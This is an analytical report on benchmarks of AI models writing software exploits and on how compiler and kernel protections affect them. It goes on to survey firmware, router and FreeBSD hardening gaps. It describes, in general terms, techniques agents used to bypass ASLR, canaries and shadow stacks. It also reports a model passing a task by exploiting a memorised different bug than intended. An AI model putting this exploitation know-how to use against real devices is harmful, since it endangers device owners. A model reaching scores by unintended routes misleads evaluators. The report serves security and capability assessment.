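Stronger models lost a smaller share of their exploits when protections were added. Mythos Preview exploited about three times as many bugs as GPT-5.4 without protections and 15 times as many with them. Scores measured without protections therefore understate the relative gap between models on protected software, and no fixed percentage can convert them into protected scores.

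Some of the percentages rest on very few exploits. Of Mythos Preview's 12 kernel exploits, 3 survived, so the 95% confidence interval for its survival rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The table is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 does better against kernel protections.

The exploits that still worked with the protections on mostly used known weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that agents got past ASLR by overwriting only part of a pointer or by guessing a few remaining bits, and past KASLR by changing data at predictable places or by using timing leaks. GPT-5.4's detailed V8 exploit failed because ASLR kept the model from working out addresses reliably and the sandboxes blocked its forged objects.

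### What the re-run can't separate

Part of the fall from 157 to 45 may be chance. Wang and colleagues made one attempt per task and did not repeat the unprotected runs, so nobody knows how many of the 157 tasks Mythos Preview would have solved a second time. On the 18 V8 bugs it exploited in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three. If ExploitGym were similar, repeating those 157 tasks without protections would have produced about 105 successes, and the protections would account for the fall from 105 to 45. That is a loss of 57%, compared with 71% in the raw figures. The effect is still large, but the estimate is rough because the success rate comes from a different test.

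The two-hour time limit may explain some of the rest. Mythos Preview's successful unprotected runs took 55 minutes on average. Getting past ASLR adds work, so some exploits may have failed only because the agent ran out of time. In a separate six-hour unprotected run, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped solving new ones after 30 minutes.

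The re-run also leaves out attacks that used a different bug from the one in the task. Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 tasks but used a different bug on 69 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210 and used a different bug on 90 of those. Wang and colleagues don't count these attacks as successes, so they didn't test them again. A real attacker would use whichever bug worked, and that choice could matter more with protections on, because one bug may reveal an address when another doesn't.

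The survival rates cover only the protections that ExploitGym can turn on or off. Fewer of the 45 exploits would probably work on a system that also enforces a shadow stack or memory tagging.

### The step where models stop

ExploitBench's milestones measure how far each model got against V8 with its protections on. For each kind of ability, the table counts the bugs, out of 41, on which a model demonstrated at least one ability of that kind in any of three runs.

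| Model | Inside the V8 heap sandbox | Outside it | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The five publicly available models in the table gained some control inside the sandbox in 54 cases and escaped it in two. With the sandbox off, some of those 54 cases would have given the model access to the whole process. This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of a single protection, although a model needed only one of four abilities to be counted as having some control, and it also had to contend with ASLR.

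Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the public models much, because most of them stopped making progress before they ran out of turns. The software around the model made a small difference. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on one bug when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

Outside browsers, agents usually get stuck on finding a memory address. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a 2026 conference poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 capture-the-flag tasks from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had three one-hour attempts at every task. Two experienced exploit developers then read the logs of the failed runs to find the last stage the agent had completed.

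| Stage | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Solved the task | 11 | 16 |

Most of the losses occurred when agents triggered the bug but did not leak an address. In one task, Codex CLI gained control of which instruction the processor would execute next, but it had no valid address to supply because it had skipped the leak.

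Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers even with more time. Their follow-up only partly supports this. Doubling the time limit raised Claude Code from 11 solved tasks to 16 and Codex CLI from 16 to 23, which eliminated more than half of Codex CLI's failures. On eight of the hardest tasks, giving the agents the logs of their earlier failures raised the success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%. ASLR evidently slowed these agents a lot, but it stopped them on fewer tasks than the one-hour results suggest. The poster reports no runs with ASLR off, so the size of the effect can't be calculated from it.

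### Seven function calls past a shadow stack

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a January 2026 experiment with much stronger protections than ExploitGym's. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios, which varied the protections, the goal (such as opening a command shell or writing a file) and the constraints. In some scenarios, for example, the agent couldn't assume a known heap layout or hardcode offsets in the exploit.

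GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits, most in under an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. That limit was enough for every scenario except the hardest.

In one of Heelan's QuickJS tests, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan turned on ASLR, NX, full RELRO, fine-grained CFI for QuickJS, a hardware shadow stack and a sandbox that blocked launching a shell. He also removed QuickJS's own functions for using files. The shadow stack ruled out return-oriented programming, so GPT-5.2 chained seven complete function calls through the C library instead. Finding this solution took 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or roughly $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

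According to Heelan, the model used known gaps in these protections, as human exploit developers do, and did not defeat any of them in a new way. For example, the CFI covered QuickJS itself, but the model's exploit went through the C library.

GPT-5.4 is a later model than GPT-5.2, but far weaker protections stopped 51 of its 54 exploits in ExploitGym. The type of target probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who can run a script inside the target can read an address and use it in the same run, and Heelan's bug let the agents read and change all of the process's memory. Many of ExploitGym's userspace targets process a file or a block of data, so the attacker may have to choose every byte of the input before learning anything from the target. Results from Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's test on real software, fit this explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited four of five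 language runtimes but only five of 14 file parsers, though the numbers are small and OpenAI has not disclosed the protections.

QuickJS is also at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan therefore took the result as a sign that models would soon exploit those engines, but did not claim that they already could.

### From 18 bugs to a perfect score

In May 2026, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs, or 44%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. The two figures measure different things. Lee and Brumley counted the bugs on which the model ran arbitrary code in at least one of three runs. OpenAI averaged the share of the 16 milestones reached on each bug over five attempts, but gave a bug full credit if any attempt ended in arbitrary code.

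Most of this difference disappears at exactly 100%. An average of 100% means that Astra reached all 16 milestones on every bug, and one of those milestones is arbitrary code execution, so it achieved that in all 41 tasks. The fair comparison is therefore 18 of 41 with three attempts against 41 of 41 with five. The two extra attempts probably explain only a small part of the gap.

Astra's recall of old bugs may account for more of its measured success than the missing protections do. In the task built around CVE-2023-6702, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the intended bug, then recalled a different one, CVE-2024-0517, that was also present in that old version of V8 and used it to run arbitrary code. The task still counted as solved. Astra got past V8's protections in all 41 tasks, but not always with the intended bug, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training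 inflated the score.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer version of the test, which uses 20 bugs disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Memorisation may explain some of the drop from 100%, but the measure may also have changed. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution. Since 39% of 20 bugs is 7.8, the figure can't be the share of bugs exploited. It would fit 39 successes in 100 attempts, with five attempts per bug. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance, at least one of five would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61^5). Real bugs differ in difficulty, so the share exploited at least once in five attempts would be lower than 92%, but possibly still well above 39%.

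During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown bugs and used them in its exploits. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company's earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown V8 bugs outside the benchmark that together escaped the heap sandbox. Some models can therefore find for themselves the second bug that a sandbox escape requires.

The choice of bugs also affects these scores. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited at least 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs (9%), compared with 44% in ExploitBench. ExploitBench supplied the patch and allowed three runs. ExploitGym also includes many bugs reported by automated testing, some of which may not be exploitable.

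### Twelve more hours for the stable browser

OpenAI's expert-led browser test gives a before-and-after comparison on a complete product. Astra had to find the bugs itself and turn them into an exploit that also escaped the browser's sandbox. It had the source code, web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas.

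Astra took 29 hours to achieve its first success, on the build that lacked some production protections, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the stable release. The additional protections in the stable release therefore delayed this attack by at most 12 hours, or about 40% of the original time. The true delay may be shorter, because any exploit needs some adjustment when the build changes. Astra might also have needed more than 41 hours if it had started with the stable release, without an easier version to practise on.

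In ExploitGym, by contrast, switching on protections eliminated most exploits. But the model had to start again with one assigned bug and limited time, while in the browser test it could keep its working exploit and look for more bugs. In OpenAI's operating-system test, which took less time than either browser stage, Astra found a bug in a hardened kernel and used it to gain full privileges within 12 hours.

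Irregular's results seem to contradict these successes. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that none of the 86 involved a fully hardened target. One was an attack on a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, and notes that a complete attack would need another exploit to escape the sandbox.

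At least some of the resources given to the models differed. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access for attempts lasting more than a day. OpenAI also supplied source code. Irregular used off-the-shelf software and hardware, and in at least one phone challenge the model had to reverse-engineer the system first.

The two companies also report different kinds of results. OpenAI mentions "several" evaluations and details two successes, but doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break. Irregular reports its results on a fixed set of challenges, including failures. If its fully hardened targets were the seven challenges in its Elite category, which no model solved, a model with a 20% chance on each would still fail all seven about one time in five (0.8^7 = 21%). In that case, Irregular's result is compatible with a model that sometimes defeats hardened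 software when given enough time.

Predicted difficulty did not reliably match Astra's success rate. Astra solved 63% of Irregular's Easy challenges and 30% of the Medium ones, but 39% of the Hard ones.

### ExploitGym scores since May

OpenAI's ExploitGym scores have risen sharply, but the order of the models shows that the scale has moved.

| Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
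| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview version | 25.95% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated version | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The June figures come from CyberMaterial and the November ones from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, yet its November score is seven points lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score, probably because OpenAI had moved to a new internal version of the test with stricter isolation. Only the scores for GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI published side by side, can be safely compared, and they show an improvement of about half.

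No public account of GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% on ExploitGym seems to specify which protections were on. The best clue is OpenAI's statement in August that ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym partly because it leaves more protections enabled, such as the V8 sandbox. OpenAI was therefore running ExploitGym with at least that sandbox off, and probably measured GPT-6 Cyber the same way. If only 29% of GPT-6 Cyber's exploits still worked with the protections on, as with Mythos Preview, its score would fall to about 14%. That estimate is probably too low for a stronger model, since the better models in May lost a smaller share of their exploits.

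In January, Heelan urged AI companies to publish how many exploits a very large token budget could produce against real targets such as the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gave such a figure in November. One run of OpenAI's cyber model, which cost $1.2 million, validated 948 ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a Linux machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 kernel bugs in all, and GPT-5.6 Sol had produced only 166 exploits with the same tools.

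All 948 are local attacks, so how many would work on a particular distribution probably depends less on KASLR than on which parts of the kernel its users can reach, for example through user namespaces.

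## Which deployed systems unprotected test targets resemble

ExploitGym's unprotected userspace programs have no canaries and load at fixed addresses. Few system programs on an up-to-date computer or phone are built this way, but most programs on home routers are, as are many on network cameras, industrial equipment and network storage devices. These devices mostly run Linux, but their makers compile the software themselves and often leave out protections that large distributions include.

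### Protections in firmware

Firmware is the software that a device's maker installs on it. A router's firmware is usually a small but complete Linux system, packed into a single file that anyone can download from the maker's website. Researchers can unpack this file and check each program for the traces that protections leave without buying the router.

*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) draws on a collection of 18,020 firmware images from 38 vendors, released from 1998 to 2021. The researchers could unpack 10,685 of them, which contained about 3 million program and library files and nearly 8,000 Linux kernels. For comparison, they ran the same checks on 34,000 files from Debian's desktop packages.

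A much smaller 2024 study, *State of OT/IoT routers in the software supply chain*, covers five firmware images for industrial, office and home routers. The security company Forescout carried it out with Finite State, which analyses firmware. The table gives the share of files with each protection.

| Protection | Yu and colleagues, all files | Yu and colleagues, average across vendors | Forescout, five images | Debian desktop packages |
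|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack (NX) | 76.2% | 41.5% | 65% | 99.7% |
| Stack canary | 29.7% | 10.7% | 31% | 85.3% |
| FORTIFY_SOURCE | 22.5% | 3.5% | – | 55.6% |
| RELRO, partial or full | 18.3% | 5.2% | 41% | 98.1% |
| PIE | 11.6% | 16.5% | 75% | 94.0% |

Two makers of network storage devices, Synology and QNAP, supplied more than half of the files in the large study and use canaries far more than most other vendors. Excluding their files lowers the share with canaries from 29.7% to about 3.3%. The study also counts published firmware rather than devices in use, so a router that sold ten million units counts the same as one that sold a thousand.

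Vendors differ widely. AVM, a German router maker, had canaries in 82% of its files and PIE in 91% of its programs, close to Debian's figures. Netgear had 2% and 11%, and eleven vendors had no canaries at all. Router hardware can evidently run protected programs, so Yu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to vendors' choices, whether deliberate or not. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with an Arm processor, all five protections together made programs about 11% slower and 17% larger.

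Individual products can have less protection than the average. In slides about the study, Yu and colleagues reproduce older measurements of the Asus RT-AC55U router. None of its 334 program files had a canary, a non-executable stack or support for ASLR.

Many routers lack NX because Linux needed an executable stack on MIPS, a processor design common in cheap network equipment. MIPS doesn't fully define how some floating-point instructions behave, and Linux emulated these instructions by running small pieces of code on the stack. A kernel patch in 2016 removed the need for the stack to be executable.

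There is less evidence about cameras. Yu and colleagues could extract kernels but no programs from the firmware of Hikvision, the camera maker with the most firmware images in their collection. Firmware from TENVIS, a smaller brand, had neither canaries nor non-executable stacks. Moxa, which makes industrial network equipment, did better than most router makers, with canaries in 39% of its files and PIE in 32% of its programs.

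Firmware kernels have even fewer protections than the programs. Of the 2,831 kernels that Yu and colleagues could check for canaries, 159 (5.6%) had them. None of the 2,062 they checked for KASLR had it, and nearly all were versions released before Linux offered KASLR on their processors. On average, vendors built a kernel more than five years after its version was released.

### Whether firmware is improving

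In 2019, the independent testing lab Cyber-ITL studied how firmware protections had changed over time. Its survey covered 4,956 firmware versions, dating back as far as 2003, from 22 vendors, according to Schneier's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*. Firmware updates made protection slightly worse overall. TechRadar's *Firmware security has barely improved over last decade* reports 299 changes for the better and 360 for the worse.

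Parker Thompson, the lab's lead engineer, suggested a plausible cause in Decipher's *Data shows IoT security is moving backward*. A team adds a new library, finds that it won't build with a hardening flag, and removes the flag. The product still works, and nobody tests whether the protection is still there.

Yu and colleagues found clear progress only with NX, which rose from almost none of the programs released before 2010 to nearly all of the most recent ones. Kernel canaries also became more common as vendors moved to newer versions of Linux, but the other protections barely changed. Of about 279,000 files that the researchers followed from the first to the last firmware version containing them, 438 gained canaries and 284 lost them.

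Forescout's 2024 figures for PIE and RELRO look better, but they don't establish a trend. They cover only five images, and Forescout warns that its averages can mislead because the images differ so much. The two studies also count PIE differently. Yu and colleagues counted only main programs, while Forescout's figure is for position-independent "executable/code" and so probably includes shared libraries, which are nearly always position-independent. The canary figures, which are easier to compare, are almost the same (30% and 31%). There seems to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 as large as the 2022 one.

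Forescout found that firmware with newer components tends to have better protections. If vendors gradually replace their oldest tools and libraries, protection rates should rise even without a deliberate decision about security.

### Programs that lack both canaries and PIE

ExploitGym's unprotected programs lack both canaries and PIE, but surveys usually report each protection separately. The share of real programs that lack both is therefore unknown, although the separate shares limit the range it could fall in.

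Yu and colleagues examined about 1.34 million embedded programs that load their libraries at start-up. Of these, 69.1% lacked canaries and 88.3% lacked PIE. If the two protections occurred independently, 61.0% of the programs (0.691 × 0.883), or about 818,000, would lack both.

The true share of programs with neither protection could be anywhere from 57.4% to 69.1%. It is lowest if no program has both a canary and PIE, because then 30.9% + 11.7% = 42.6% of programs have one or the other. It is highest if every PIE program also has a canary, because then the 69.1% of programs without a canary also lack PIE.

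The same calculation with Forescout's averages gives a much less useful answer.

| Study | Lack canaries | Lack PIE | Lack both, lowest | Lack both, if independent | Lack both, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 69.1% | 88.3% | 57.4% | 61.0% | 69.1% |
| Forescout | 69% | 25% | 0% | 17% | 25% |

Treating the two protections as independent is a poor guess, because a vendor sets up its build tools once and the settings then apply to everything it compiles. If two vendors have the same number of programs, and one uses both protections everywhere while the other uses neither, each protection is missing from half of the programs. Half of the programs also lack both, whereas independence would predict a quarter.

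Something similar happens with Buildroot, a popular tool for assembling small Linux systems. It didn't fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after they appeared in GCC. Yu and colleagues identified 690 firmware images made with Buildroot. The vendors had used versions that were five years old on average, and most of the images came from versions released in 2012 or earlier, which supported none of the five protections. Every program the vendors built with those versions lacks both canaries and PIE, which pushes the share of programs with neither towards the top of its range.

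QNAP shifts the share in the other direction. About 80% of its files had canaries, but fewer than 8% of its programs were PIE, so it had clearly enabled canaries without PIE. The true share for the whole collection is probably above 61%, but either way, most of the embedded programs in the study have neither protection, like ExploitGym's unprotected targets.

The test targets and routers may not match on ASLR as a whole. ExploitGym turns it off for the entire system, whereas a router with ordinary Linux settings would still randomize the addresses of the libraries and the stack. Yu and colleagues inspected files without running them, so they couldn't see how each device's kernel was set. The difference may be small anyway on 32-bit processors, which most routers use, because so few address bits are random.

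### Storage boxes, old computers and microcontrollers

ExploitGym runs on x86 processors, which few of the devices in the firmware study use. About 69% of the unpacked images were for MIPS and 24% for 32-bit Arm. Only 609 images, or 6%, were for x86, and over 90% of those came from QNAP and Synology.

Among the devices surveyed, storage boxes from QNAP and Synology most closely match ExploitGym's userspace targets. They run Linux on the same kind of processor, nearly all of their programs have NX, and most of those programs load at a fixed address. The match is weaker for canaries, which QNAP used widely and Synology used in 44% of its files. The QNAP images date from 2016 to 2018, so newer models may differ.

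Commercial Linux programs can have the same gaps on an otherwise well-protected server or desktop, because their protections depend on the vendor's build settings, not the distribution's. Nobody seems to have counted how many do.

Old desktop systems match the test targets only in part. In the comparison that Yu and colleagues reproduce in their slides, 79% of the files on an Ubuntu 16.04 desktop had canaries and 99% had NX, but only 23% supported ASLR. Ubuntu 16.04 was the last release before PIE became a default on 64-bit x86. Its main programs mostly load at fixed addresses, as in the tests, but its canaries would stop many stack overflows.

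Free support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. A Windows 10 PC that no longer gets updates lacks fixes for newly discovered bugs, but it still has DEP, ASLR and Control Flow Guard. Most old Android phones also lack fixes for new bugs but still randomise addresses, because Android has required position-independent executables (PIE) since version 5.0. Usage statistics for these systems therefore show roughly how many devices miss security updates, not how many resemble an unprotected target. An attacker has more bugs to choose from on an outdated PC, but still has to deal with randomised addresses. A closer match on Windows would be a machine from before XP Service Pack 2, and few of those can still be in use.

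Microcontrollers, the small chips in appliances, sensors and car parts, have fewer protections than any ExploitGym target. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these devices often have no memory management unit, the circuitry a processor uses to give each program its own addresses and to set permissions for each page. Without it, the usual forms of ASLR and NX are impossible. Their software is also very different from Linux, and may have no separate kernel to attack or command shell to open. None of the public tests covered here includes such a target. A model's score on Linux programs that lack the same protections is therefore little evidence of how well it would exploit microcontrollers.

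### FreeBSD and the Mythos Preview exploit

The kernel of FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system separate from Linux, lacks KASLR, one of the protections that ExploitGym switches off. FreeBSD is maintained and widely respected. Plura's *FreeBSD 15* describes it as suited mainly to servers and appliances, and other products, such as the firewall system OPNsense, are based on it.

FreeBSD's ordinary programs are better protected. FreeBSD has randomised their addresses by default on 64-bit systems since version 13.2, according to its *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, and it builds the programs in its base system as PIE. The manual page for version 15.1, *mitigations(7)*, also lists strong canaries, stack-clash protection and partial RELRO, with full RELRO as a build option. This is close to Debian's package defaults. Software from outside the base system may have less protection.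 HardenedBSD, a rival project, says only a few of FreeBSD's third-party packages are PIE.

FreeBSD's developers, however, still compile the version 15.1 kernel with the plain canary flag, and it always loads at the same address. Because that address isn't secret, FreeBSD doesn't treat a leaked kernel address as a serious problem. On the advice of FreeBSD's security team, cs.lee filed one such leak as informational (*kcmp comparison results leak kernel object address ordering*, 2026).

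Both gaps mattered in spring 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's NFS server, which shares files over a network, and wrote an exploit for it with no human help after the initial request. The exploit gave an attacker elsewhere on the network full control of the server without a password.

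The bug was a stack overflow, which a canary would normally catch. But the compiler added no canary because the buffer was an array of integers, which the plain stack-protector flag doesn't cover. The kernel also had no KASLR, so all of its code was at known addresses and the model could exploit the overflow without a second bug to leak an address. The attack was remote, and Project Zero concluded that KASLR matters mainly against remote attackers.

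Carlini and colleagues state that every exploit they describe worked "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". This is correct for FreeBSD, which ran with its normal protections. But even a fully protected FreeBSD kernel has no KASLR, like the Linux kernels in ExploitGym's unprotected runs. "Hardened" here describes a system in its own best configuration, which may be weaker than another system's default.

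FreeBSD's security advisory (2026) lists all supported versions as affected by this attack, but only if the kernel has loaded an extra module that the NFS file-sharing service uses for Kerberos, a login system common in large organisations. Anthropic's report to the project, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, confirms that the module isn't loaded by default. The test machine ran an unmodified 14.4 release kernel, but the testers had to set up NFS themselves.

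The same model found several Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences. The model did gain full control of Linux as a local user, typically by combining two to four bugs, one of them to find the kernel's address. The comparison only loosely supports the idea that the missing protections made FreeBSD easier to exploit, because the bugs were different. The FreeBSD bug allowed a large overflow with bytes of the attacker's choice, and the Linux bugs may simply have been harder to exploit.

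Another FreeBSD kernel bug of 2026, CVE-2026-3038, is a better comparison. Both bugs were stack overflows in the same kernel, without KASLR, but this time the function had a canary. According to the FreeBSD description, the overflow always overwrote the canary, so the kernel crashed and the attacker didn't gain control. A crash still disrupts a server, and the description warns that a further bug might reveal the canary.

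In May, Johnston (2026), in *kernel*, closed one of the gaps by switching FreeBSD's kernel to the strong canary flag, which raised the number of protected functions from about 1,500 to about 9,000. He noted that the flag would have made the NFS bug harder to exploit. The change increased the size of the kernel's code by about 1.6%, and benchmarks in the FreeBSD code review showed no consistent slowdown.

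Users will have waited more than half a year for a release with the strong flag. Johnston copied the change to the branch for version 15 releases on 15 June, three days after Percival (2026) finalised version 15.1 in *Update in preparation for 15.1-RELEASE*, so version 15.1 almost certainly has the plain flag. Version 15.2 should be the first release with the strong flag, and it was still in beta testing in mid-November (FreshBSD, 2026).

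### Where the resemblance ends

A model that exploits a quarter of the unprotected programs in a test may not be able to exploit a quarter of similar bugs in routers, because success depends on more than missing protections.

The processor is the most obvious difference. An exploit for x86 won't run on a MIPS or Arm router. A model that can write x86 exploits may be less able to write them for MIPS or Arm, which have less public material to learn from, or it may adapt easily. No public test has run the same bugs on x86 and MIPS, so the size of the effect is unknown.

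ExploitGym's agent also has the source code of every target. Router firmware contains many open-source programs, but the vendor's own programs, such as the web interface for changing settings, usually come without source code.

Missing source code is becoming less of an obstacle. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploit chains from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code. Carlini and colleagues also had the model reconstruct approximate source code from closed programs and then search it for bugs. Debugging symbols, which record the names of functions and variables, make this easier, and 35% of the files in Forescout's firmware study still contained them.

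Practising on a router is harder than practising on a test target that the agent can run and reset at will. An attacker has to buy the router and find a way into it, or get its firmware to run in an emulator. Even unpacking the firmware can fail. Yu and colleagues couldn't unpack 41% of the images they downloaded, and more than half of the images that failed were encrypted or didn't contain Linux.

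The attacker also has to reach the vulnerable program. In ExploitGym, the agent's input goes straight to it. On a router, the program may accept connections only from the home network, or may never run. Yu and colleagues checked every program file they found, including ones the device might not use, so their percentages don't describe the programs that an attacker on the internet can reach.

Some differences favour the attacker. ExploitGym's userspace bugs come from projects that Google tests constantly. A router's own programs may never have been tested this way, so their bugs could be simpler to exploit. Firmware kernels are often so old that attackers can choose among many published bugs. Owners are also probably less likely to notice a router restarting at night than a desktop program that keeps crashing.

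The resemblance is even weaker for kernels. ExploitGym's kernel tasks use fairly recent versions of Linux, while nearly half of the firmware kernels in the study belonged to the 2.x series, whose last version came out in 2011. Both lack KASLR, but the code around the bug has changed so much that an exploit for one would rarely work on the other.

### Attacks on unprotected devices

One could object that these differences matter less than the number of devices. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 35 billion embedded devices in use, so a model that succeeded against even a small fraction of them would compromise an enormous number. An attacker also doesn't need a new exploit for each device, because vendors reuse files. Only 8.9% of the files in the study were unique, and some files were in products from ten vendors.

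Many of these devices have known vulnerabilities. Forescout found an average of 161 in the main components of each firmware image, including 20 exploitable ones in the kernel. Vumetric's *OpenWrt dominates, but vulnerabilities persist in OT/IoT router firmware* (2024) quotes Forescout as saying it found tens of thousands of internet-exposed devices running outdated firmware.

The vulnerable programs are no better protected than the rest. Yu and colleagues examined 1,360 files from 369 devices that contained a serious flaw in software from the chipmaker Realtek. Of these files, 3.5% had canaries and 2.5% had PIE, so an attacker with a working exploit for one device would usually face neither protection.

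Attackers are interested in such devices. Fraunhofer FKIE (2022), a German research institute that surveys home routers, cites criminal networks based on the Mirai malware and state-sponsored attacks on critical infrastructure. Mirai takes over connected devices and uses them together, for example to flood a website with traffic.

However, this is weak evidence that better exploit writing would make things much worse. The original Mirai spread by trying factory passwords, which requires no memory corruption. Many other attacks on routers use command injection, where a device runs text from the attacker as a system command. Canaries and ASLR don't stop either method. As long as these simple methods work, attackers have little reason to pay for a model that can write memory-corruption exploits.

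Forescout reports that default passwords are becoming less common, which may make attackers more dependent on software bugs. Models that write exploits cheaply would then most affect the devices that are easiest to exploit and slowest to receive fixes.

File reuse could also help defenders. Boing Boing's *Assessing the security of devices by measuring how many difficult things the programmers tried to do* (2019) quotes Cyber-ITL's hope that one fix, for example in Buildroot, could reach many products at once. But Buildroot has supported canaries since 2013, and years later vendors were still using older versions without that support. Routers already in homes will get the protections only if their makers rebuild the old programs and the owners install the update.
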